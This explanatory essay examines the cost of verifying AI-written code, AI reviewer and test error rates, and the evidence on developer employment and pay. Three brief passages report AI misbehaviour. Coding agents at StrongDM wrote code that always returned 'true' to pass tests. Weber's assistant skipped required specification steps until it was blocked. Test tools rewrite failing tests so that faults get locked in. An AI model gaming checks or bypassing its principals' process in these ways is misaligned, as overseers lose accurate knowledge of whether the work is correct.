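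It also does not measure code quality directly. A 20% rise in releases would be worth less if the new versions had more faults, and worth more if agents had fixed existing faults.

The agents in the study are also out of date. All the participants had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and the results run only to early 2026. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which suggests that better models mattered more than practice with the tool. Models have improved much since then, and Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents take on later stages. But if newer agents only open more pull requests, the queues will grow faster than the number of releases. Finished software can keep pace with code only if agents also take over much of the checking.

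## Whether cheap tokens can also check the code

People who expect rapid change and people who think human judgement limits it disagree mainly about whether agents can take over checking the code. If they can, most of the cost of finished software becomes the cost of tokens and falls as tokens get cheaper.

### What checking adds to the cost of a change

Suppose an agent uses $2 of tokens on each attempt, a reviewer who costs $100 an hour spends 30 minutes checking it, and the team accepts half of the attempts. Each accepted change costs (2 + 50) / 0.5, or $104, by the formula in the first section.

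| What changes | Cost per accepted change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $104 |
| Tokens become free | $100 |
| The team accepts three-quarters of attempts | $69 |
| Review takes half as long | $54 |
| A model does the review for 10 cents | $4.20 |

Once a model does the review, a tenfold price cut lowers the whole cost tenfold, to 42 cents. But the figure in the last row holds only if the model accepts exactly the changes a good human reviewer would. If it also accepts bad changes, they will cost the firm money later.

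### Tests and the mistakes they share with the code

Agents can write tests in seconds and run them for almost nothing. But *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that a test needs both an input and a judgement of whether the output is correct. Inputs are easy to generate, but judging the output requires some basis for deciding what is correct.

Suppose a shop wants to take 10% off orders of $100 or more, but the task description says "over $100". The agent writes code that gives no discount on an order of exactly $100, and a test that expects no discount. The test passes, and so would any number of other tests based on the same description. Only someone who knows what the shop wanted can see the mistake.

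The code can mislead a test writer too. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by five models and asked the models to write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, while tests written without it caught 25%. A model that sees the code tends to treat what the program does as what it should do, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help. Both rates might be higher with today's best models, since most of the five were small. The researchers also deliberately chose faults that were hard to expose. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests caught at most about 30% of faults, even with inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour.

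Bad tests can also make faults harder to remove. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) put small faults into 145 pull requests from three open-source projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed. They then had a model write tests for the faulty code. Between 2.4% and 4.8% of the tests exposed the fault, while 8% to 17% passed on the faulty code and would fail if someone corrected it. Most of the faults locked in this way stayed locked in through later changes to the project.

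This happens partly because test-writing tools usually treat the code as correct, so they rewrite or discard any test that fails. A tool could report the failure instead, but then someone has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. Firms can get more from cheap tokens by having a separate agent write tests from the task description before any code exists. Tests are most reliable when the right behaviour is already known, for example when an agent reorganises a program that works.

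### How many defects AI reviewers find

A second model can also read a change and decide whether to accept it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude models review 90 patches (proposed edits) that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. All the patches had passed a benchmark's standard tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a further check of the labels.

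| Reviewer and effort setting | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Cheaper tokens would do little to improve these reviewers. Moving Opus from low to medium effort caught 11 more wrong patches at 41 cents each. Moving it from medium to high effort caught only one more, for $2.30, which is still little compared with the cost of a person's time. Repeating the review may not help either, since Opus gave the same verdict all 20 times it reviewed a patch again at high effort.

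These numbers may understate the reviewers' ability. They saw only patches that had already passed one set of tests, so the easy mistakes were gone. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stricter test may have required behaviour that the original bug report did not, so accepting some of those patches may have been reasonable.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 known defects in open-source Python projects, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the defects. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful in some way. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people, not decide what gets merged.

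The benchmark is harder than it looks because every defect in it got into the project, missed by anyone who reviewed the original change. Finding a third of them would therefore be a real improvement. But the benchmark doesn't show how often people would catch the same defects, or how often AI would miss the ones people do catch. Human reviewers also do more than look for defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a Microsoft study in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect.

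An AI reviewer can save money without replacing anyone. In the $104 example, half of the agent's changes were bad. At the error rates in the table, Opus at medium effort would reject 29% of all the changes if it screened them first, and a person would review the rest. The cost per accepted change would fall to about $80, and free tokens would lower it only to $75.

### Comparing several versions

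Cheap tokens make it affordable to build the same program several times and compare the results. Engineers call this N-version programming and have used it where failures have serious consequences. If three versions each give a wrong answer 10% of the time, independently, at least two of them are wrong only 2.8% of the time, so a majority vote would remove most of the errors.

The calculation changes if the versions make the same mistakes. Suppose all three are wrong together in 5% of cases, and their other errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding more versions can never bring that below 5%.

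*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tried this with 23 models, five agent systems and three programming languages. Failures were concentrated in a few kinds of bug that kept reappearing in versions that were supposed to be different. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers twelve models and 224 problems, also found that shared failures limit what voting can achieve. When versions disagree, at least one is wrong, and someone may have to work out which. Comparing versions won't reveal the error if they all misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way.

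Shared mistakes also weaken AI review, because a model that would have made the same error is unlikely to flag it. Using a reviewer from another company may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, but also more between models that are individually accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors overlapped about as much between providers as within one when models judged which of two answers was better. Neither result is specific to code review. But as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains, agreement alone doesn't show whether two models are both right or both wrong.

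### Proofs and trial releases

Formal proof avoids this problem. It shows that a program meets a precise mathematical description for every possible input, and a small conventional program called a proof checker verifies each step. The checker rejects any invalid proof, even if the model that wrote it has the same blind spots as the one that wrote the code. Repeated attempts are therefore especially useful here, because an agent can try a thousand proofs without anyone having to read the failed ones.

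Someone still has to check that the description is right. A person who wants a program that sorts a list might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets that requirement. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the hardware and other software. They suit encryption, compilers and access rules better than a shop's checkout page, where much of the difficulty is finding out what customers want.

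Trial releases check a program in real use instead of against a written description. A firm gives the new version to perhaps 1% of its users and switches back automatically if errors rise or sales fall. This catches crashes, slow pages and clashes with other systems that nobody had written a test for, and an agent can monitor the measurements continuously.

Rare faults are harder to catch this way. A fault that affects one visit in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 visits. Someone also has to choose what to measure, since a program can give wrong answers without crashing. And switching back to the old version can't undo some kinds of damage, such as leaked medical records or a payment sent to the wrong account.

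### What happens to agents' code in real projects

Laboratory tests leave out the developer who steers the agent and corrects it along the way. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected real sessions from developers who had chosen to log their work with agents in public projects. In the first release, in April, the data covered 205 projects, and 44% of the agents' code survived into the developers' commits. By September, the data covered 707 projects and the share had risen to 59%.

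This differs from the share of changes accepted, because a developer may keep a change after deleting half of its lines. But it does show that people were still discarding a lot of what they had paid for. In the April data, the tokens for 100 committed lines cost a median of only 13 cents in sessions where agents wrote nearly all the code. Paying a reviewer $100 an hour to read those lines for just one minute would cost $1.67.

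Baumann and colleagues also used the program Semgrep to check the code before and after each commit for patterns known to cause security problems.

| Who wrote the committed code | Possible vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 |
| People and agents together | 0.15 |
| Agents, at least 99% of it | 0.47 |

The rate for code written almost entirely by agents was about 3.8 times the rate for code written by people alone, down from about nine times in April. Agents may have improved, or the newer projects may be different. The researchers call the third group "vibe coding", a term that often means accepting code without looking at it, but these developers weren't passive. Across all three groups, users interrupted or objected to the agent's work after about half of their prompts.

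The sample is self-selected. About 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool, and developers who abandoned all of an agent's work left no record of it. The projects where agents write everything may also be riskier software, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference agents caused. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. In about 110,000 pull requests from the summer of 2025, agents' code later changed more than people's code, which could mean that it had more faults or that the projects were developing faster.

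### Software that nobody has read

Some developers no longer read all the code. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) is an experience report on a program for grading exams. Weber, a computer scientist at the University of St. Gallen, had an AI assistant write the whole program. Instead of reviewing the code line by line, she relied on automated tests and tried each feature with real data. The first version took three working days, and she used it to grade 27 students.

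By July the program had 804 tests, but they missed the worst problems. Four features passed every test and failed in use because the tests had used stand-ins for the web browser and the language model. One was a document preview that real browsers blocked. In the most serious case, edits to one exam appeared in another. Several hundred tests missed this, and a person found it by noticing it on the screen. A report for students matched its description exactly but was still wrong, because it had checkboxes where students needed readable explanations.

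The assistant also skipped steps in Weber's process. On one day, only five of its 39 code commits had the required written specification. After she blocked it from changing the main version directly, 22 of 27 commits had one.

In this case, nobody read the code and the program did its job, so checking doesn't have to mean line-by-line review. But someone who knew what the program was for had to keep using it, and Weber and colleagues found that this limited progress more than writing code did. Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so her judgement was available immediately, while developers in most firms have to wait for someone else's. One project by one person can't show how often such problems occur.

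StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, has tried to automate that judgement as well. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), its technology chief sets out two rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it. People decide what the software should do and which situations it has to handle, and agents do the rest.

Tests alone weren't enough at first, because agents took shortcuts such as writing code that always returned "true". The team then wrote scenarios, descriptions of what a user does from start to finish. It often kept them outside the codebase, where the agents couldn't rewrite them to fit the code. A model estimated what fraction of the scenario runs would satisfy the user. The team also had agents build working copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour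 without paying for the real services or overloading them.

McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. That would pay for 20 half-hour human reviews at $100 an hour. If all the tokens were spent on checking, the factory would be cheaper than human review only for an engineer whose agents produced more than 20 changes a day. A tenfold cut in token prices would lower that threshold to two changes a day, so the price of tokens matters a great deal to a firm that works this way.

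It is unclear whether the method produces reliable software, because McCarthy gives no defect rates, no record of security incidents and no comparison with code that people had reviewed. StrongDM released the agent at the centre of its factory, but Willison found that the release contained three files of specifications and no code, so outsiders can't judge the factory's work from it. The copies of Slack and Google Docs behave as the team believes the real services do, so they could hide faults, as the stand-ins in Weber's tests did. The model that judges the results may also miss the same faults as the one that wrote the code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* calls it surprising that a maker of security software treats human review as an obstacle. Rerunning the scenarios won't undo the damage if a fault lets an intruder into customers' systems.

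### When a human check is worth paying for

The error rates that Shen and colleagues measured give a rough idea of where human review is still worth its cost. They calculate that about one in six of agents' Django patches that pass the standard tests is wrong. If Opus at medium effort screens such patches, about 9% of those it accepts are still wrong. If a person then reviews every accepted patch at $50 each, the cost is about $550 per wrong patch caught, or $1,100 if the reviewer catches only half of them.

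Most mistakes in a prototype or an internal dashboard cost less than that, but one in a payment system can cost thousands of times more. Many programs contain both kinds of code. A shop might let agents change its product pages freely but require a person to approve any change that affects refunds.

People who expect rapid change can argue that this boundary will keep moving. If AI reviewers missed half as many wrong patches, the cost of finding each remaining one by hand would nearly double, and more software would not need human review. Those who think human judgement limits the change can reply that a perfect reviewer would still approve the shop's discount code, because it matches a description that is wrong. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) takes this side, arguing from a review of 67 sources that the reliability of AI-written software depends more on careful specification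 than on the models' ability. Much of that evidence is about older tools.

The evidence fits a division of labour in which agents take over most line-by-line checking of low-stakes code, while people decide what the program should do and try it out. A review by Opus already costs about 10 cents, so cheaper tokens alone would speed up this shift only a little, much less than agents that miss fewer faults would.

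## What has happened to developers' jobs and pay

In the United States, the number of people in programming jobs was still growing at the start of 2026, but much more slowly than before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Employers are also hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to AI. It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to either change, because in 2022 interest rates also rose, a tax rule changed and a hiring boom ended.

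### How far coding jobs have fallen behind

The best estimate for the whole occupation comes from *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto. They used a monthly household survey covering January 2015 to January 2026 and counted everyone in occupations that rely heavily on programming, including web developers, database administrators and some scientists. They found about 5.8 million of these "coders", more than three times the official number of software developers. Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and about 1% a year afterwards.

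Some of that slowdown could have come from the industries where coders work. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how coder employment would have grown if coders had kept the same share of jobs in every industry:

comparison growth = sum over all industries of (share of coders who work in the industry × growth in the industry's other jobs)

Suppose 60% of coders work in software services, where other jobs grow by 5%, and 40% work in banking, where other jobs grow by 1%. The comparison growth rate is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4%. If coder employment grows by only 1%, something has slowed it by 2.4 percentage points relative to other jobs in the same industries.

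Measured this way, coder employment has grown about 3.2 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release. Conditions in coders' industries therefore explain only about 0.7 points of the 3.9-point slowdown. Without the rest of the slowdown, there would be roughly 500,000 more coder jobs after three years. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated half a million jobs, since many of the people who would have held these jobs probably found other work, perhaps as managers who now do some coding. They also don't count jobs that AI created elsewhere by making the economy more productive.

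The comparison removes anything that affects all of an industry's jobs equally, such as higher interest rates that shrink software firms. The tax change may still distort it by affecting coders more than their colleagues. From 2022, American firms had to spread the deduction for research costs, which usually include developers' pay, over several years instead of taking it at once. That made developers more expensive in the short run. Studies disagree about whether firms cut research spending in response. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown in industries that employ relatively few coders, where the tax change should have mattered less.

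Firms may also have hired too many developers during the pandemic and then cut back. But coder employment in late 2022 was close to its pre-pandemic trend, so there was no obvious excess to cut.

It is less clear when the slowdown began. The gap between coders and the comparison did not widen noticeably until mid-2024, but a statistical test puts the break in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test conflates the end of the pandemic with the arrival of AI. The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When they made the group a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates still showed a slowdown, but about half lost statistical significance. They found no consistent slowdown in the jobs least exposed to AI, which makes a general change in the labour market a less likely explanation.

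Narayanan and Kapoor cite this study but argue that it can't measure self-employment, so some of the missing coders may have started their own businesses. That may be less of a problem than they suggest, because the household survey normally includes self-employed people, and Crane and Soto don't mention leaving them out. But a developer who starts a company may report being a manager, and would then not be counted as a coder.

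### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records show that the slowdown has affected young workers in AI-exposed occupations most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States, to compare occupations with different exposure to AI. They updated the results in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

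The 19% is a relative figure, and about half of it comes from growth in less exposed jobs. It also covers many occupations besides software, such as customer service and accounting. According to an earlier version of the study, cited by the American think tank AEI, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak.

The gap seems to come mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people losing or leaving their jobs. The Dallas Fed reached a similar conclusion, finding that the likelihood of young people entering the labour force getting work in the most exposed occupations within their first month has fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023.

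A modest slowdown in an occupation's growth can cut entry-level hiring sharply. Suppose a firm has 100 developers and 15 leave each year. To grow by 5%, it hires 20 people, 12 with experience and 8 without. If it then slows its growth to 1%, it needs only 16 hires. If 12 of them still have experience, entry-level hiring falls by half, although the firm is still growing and has dismissed nobody.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered other explanations for the gap. If higher interest rates were responsible, the gap should have stopped widening some time after rates peaked, but it kept growing until mid-2026. If firms were only reversing their pandemic hiring, young workers in exposed occupations should have returned to their earlier position and stayed there, but they were already back near it by November 2022 and then fell below it. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology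 firms and computer occupations, which suggests that a tax rule for software research can't explain all of it. However, this check removes most developers from the data, so it doesn't show that AI caused the decline among young developers.

The researchers caution that the gap shrinks when they account for education, and that some of the differences between occupations began before generative AI came into wide use. They also note that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The November 2025 version of the study put the decline at 16% after allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring. With improved data, estimates of this kind still point the same way but vary more with the method. The revised abstract of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* describes the results as early, descriptive indicators, not as estimates of what AI caused.

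ADP's customers may not be typical employers of software developers. ADP Research found that the United States had fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, whereas official figures show strong growth over that period. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, also points out that vacancies in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT came out, so at least the start of the decline must have had another cause.

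### Programmers and software developers

American statistics list computer programmers and software developers as separate occupations. Programmers write, modify and test code, often from someone else's design. Developers work out what users need and design the software, though many also write it. If AI mainly replaces coding, programmers should suffer first. Most of the latest figures come from WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*, which republishes official data.

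| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, May 2025 | 92,230 | 1,687,890 |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $100,390 | $135,980 |
| Projected change in jobs, 2025 to 2035 | down 7.3% | up 10.2% |

The number of programmers has fallen by 16% since May 2024, when *Computer Programmers salary* put it at 109,870. But the number was falling long before AI. *Employed full time*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, FRED, lists 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000, 425,000 in 2019 and 352,000 in 2025.

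FRED's numbers are much higher because they come from the household survey, which classifies people by how they describe their own work, while the 92,230 figure comes from employers. In the latest year, employers reported 16% fewer programmers, but the household figure rose 8%, from 325,000 to 352,000.

The distinction between programmers and developers is also blurry. Crane and Soto read a sample of the job descriptions that people gave in a government survey and found that many developers, like programmers, said they wrote code. If a company renames its programmers "software engineers", the number of programmers falls and the number of developers rises, even though the work has not changed. The long decline in the number of programmers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that employers now want judgement instead of code.

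The number of developers has grown slowly. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 1,693,800 developers in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives 1,717,800 in 2025, a rise of 1.4%. These counts are slightly higher than the number in the table because they include some self-employed people. In its latest projections, the Bureau cut its expected ten-year growth in the number of developers from 15.8% to 10.2%, which is still about three times the rate for all jobs.

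That projection is of little use for predicting a future with much better agents, because it assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) warns that if progress is much faster, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

### Job postings and seniority

Job postings respond faster than employment because firms can stop advertising within days. From February 2025, when Claude Code was released, to June 2026, software postings in the United States on Indeed rose by almost 15%, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Fortune (2026) reported in May that more than 47% of software postings mentioned AI.

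The rebound in software job postings has made up less than a tenth of the earlier fall. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* reports that postings more than doubled by 2022, a bigger boom than in any other field. With the February 2020 level set at 100, postings fell from over 200 in 2022 to about 63 in early 2025, then rose to about 72.

Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Indeed suggests that demand is growing for experienced developers who can work with AI, not for developers in general. But Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) also reports that senior roles made up 69.3% of all software postings in early 2026, compared with about 14% across the economy. If both analyses define "senior" the same way, senior postings hardly grew faster than the rest.

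If there were 100 software postings in May 2025 and 114 a year later, senior roles would account for about 79 of the 114 and 10 of the 14 added. They would have risen from 69 to 79, or about 14%, while other roles would have risen from 31 to 35, or about 13%. The rebound gives little support to the idea that demand shifted further towards senior developers in that year, though junior postings may have fallen behind earlier. Indeed's data cover advertisements, not hires, and a company may fill many junior jobs through universities without advertising each one.

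The rebound extends beyond the United States. Since January 2025, software jobs have made up a growing share of postings in most of the large developed economies that Indeed tracks, with Germany and France as exceptions. The increase is most consistent in English-speaking countries, where Indeed thinks firms may have adopted agents earlier. But a share can also rise because other postings are falling, as they were in the United States. A 2025 study of Danish workers by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Crane and Soto cite, found that using generative AI had little effect on pay or employment, but it came out too early to capture most of the effect of coding agents.

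### Why average pay can mislead

Developers' pay has not fallen. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, puts the average American developer's salary at $148,000 in 2025, slightly more than in 2021, and finds that developers also made up a larger share of the population. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average pay around 2022.

Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise if firms hire fewer juniors. Suppose a team has six senior developers on $170,000 and four juniors on $90,000, so the average is $138,000. If two juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises by about 9%, to $150,000.

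The official data give only a rough idea of pay by seniority. In May 2025, the lowest-paid tenth of developers earned less than $82,460 and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $214,670. Comparing people of the same age is a better test of whether juniors are losing out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the changes so far have been mainly in employment, not base pay. This is some evidence against Autor and Thompson's prediction that AI would lower starting pay for engineers and might create more junior jobs. But base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income, and the finding covers all occupations exposed to AI, not only developers.

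Programmers have done worse. Their median pay rose by 16% between 2019 and 2025, according to WageDex, while pay in the typical occupation rose by 24.5%. Employers appear to value pure coding less than they did, but AI is unlikely to be the main reason, because programming jobs have been disappearing since at least 2000.

### Layoffs at Block, Snap and Intuit

Several technology companies cut jobs in 2026, and news coverage often linked the cuts to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compared three of the announcements with later reporting.

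In February, Block, the company behind Cash App, announced it would lay off 4,000 people. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI was enabling "smaller and flatter teams" and pointed to improvements in models in late 2025. But Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, reported "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. She resigned, turning down a 75% raise to stay.

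In April, Snap laid off about 1,000 people. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and Snap has lost money every full year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the jobs were in its augmented reality division and covered many kinds of work. If AI had been the main reason, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect cuts to programming jobs across the company.

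Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, announced 3,000 job cuts in May alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. The press linked the cuts to the deals, but Intuit's chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI" and that the company had too many layers of management.

Narayanan and Kapoor call such cases "AI washing", which means blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons. They say they found the same pattern in every case they examined of software layoffs attributed to AI. They also cite a survey in which 59% of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because stakeholders take that explanation better than one about financial trouble.

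Financial pressure and AI can both contribute to the same layoffs. A struggling company may cut more deeply if its managers believe, even wrongly, that agents will cover for the missing staff. One Block employee's experience shows that the gains were disappointing in at least part of the company, but it doesn't show what Dorsey believed. The Intuit case is ambiguous too, because smaller teams that work with agents may need fewer managers.

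Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has indirectly led to job losses among software workers. The homework-help company Chegg and the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow both laid off staff after their users turned to AI. AI replaced these companies' products rather than the developers who built them.

### Layoff notices and cuts made in advance

New York requires firms to notify the state before large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has had a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, for layoffs affecting 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by the notices, or about 0.2%.

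Firms may be under-reporting. Executives who tell investors about AI have little to gain from telling a state labour department, and ticking the box may attract bad publicity. The notices also cover all occupations in one state, so they include relatively few developers.

Above all, a firm doesn't have to file a layoff notice when it stops hiring. If 15 of its 100 developers leave each year and it replaces only five, it will have 90 developers after a year and about 73 after three years if the same rates continue. AI could be the only reason for this decline, even though the firm laid nobody off. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that firms should prefer to shrink this way, because layoffs are expensive and cost firms the experience that lets people use AI well. That also makes a lack of AI layoffs poor evidence that AI isn't reducing demand for developers. Employment and hiring data are much more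 useful for judging this.

Many executives say they have cut jobs in anticipation of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a *Harvard Business Review* survey of over 1,000 executives around the world, in which 21% had made large cuts for this reason and another 39% had made small or moderate ones. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put into use. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at Forrester, says that nine times out of ten, companies planning AI-related layoffs don't have a working AI application ready to do the jobs.

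This may be another form of AI washing, since preparing for AI is a more flattering explanation than falling sales. But if the executives mean it, some of the slowdown that Crane and Soto measured could have come before any gain in productivity, a possibility the two raise themselves. Because hiring and firing are both costly, a firm that expects to need fewer coders soon has reason to freeze hiring now. If agents then turn out to be less useful than expected, it will have to start hiring again.

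### How the four views compare with the data

People who expect coding work to restructure quickly predicted that firms would need fewer developers. The drop in young people's employment and the slowdown among coders fit that prediction, but total employment has kept growing. It is too early to judge some of their forecasts. In May 2025, for example, Dario Amodei said AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, or by 2030.

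People who think the need for human judgement limits how much AI changes software work expected firms to keep those who decide what to build and check the results. The continued growth in developer jobs and the pay gap between developers and programmers both fit this view well. The slowdown that Crane and Soto report is harder to reconcile with it. If writing code was never the bottleneck, speeding it up shouldn't have reduced hiring by this much, unless firms cut back in anticipation or something other than AI was responsible.

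Optimists who expect cheaper software to create more work can point to the rebound in job postings, which began around the time coding agents spread. But lower interest rates or the tax deduction for domestic research, which Congress restored in July 2025, could also have helped. Crane and Soto found slower growth in coder jobs, the opposite of what the optimists expect. That isn't yet a fair test of the optimists' view, because much of the saving hasn't reached customers.

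The view that the token bill will stay large does not directly imply anything about jobs. But if employment holds steady while firms spend much more on tokens, they are mostly paying for tokens in addition to wages.

### Why steady employment is a weak test of better agents

Much of the employment evidence covers a time when coding agents were new or didn't exist. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the May 2025 employer survey combines six rounds of responses going back to November 2022. Five of those rounds came before Claude Code's release. Crane and Soto's data end in January 2026, before most of that year's model improvements. Only the ADP records and the job postings extend to the middle of 2026.

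Employment may also respond suddenly once agents become reliable enough. In the earlier five-step example, handing AI the whole chain saved human time only when its success rate reached about 67% per step. A firm might leave its staffing unchanged while agents improve from 50% to 60%, then reorganise quickly when they pass about 67%.

Steady employment can also hide a lot of substitution. Crane and Soto tested their method on bank tellers after 1980, when cash machines were taking over part of the job. The number of tellers stayed roughly flat for years, but would have grown strongly if tellers had kept their share of bank jobs. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the new branches needed tellers. Developer employment could stay steady for the same reason if demand for software grows about as fast as agents reduce the work each program needs.
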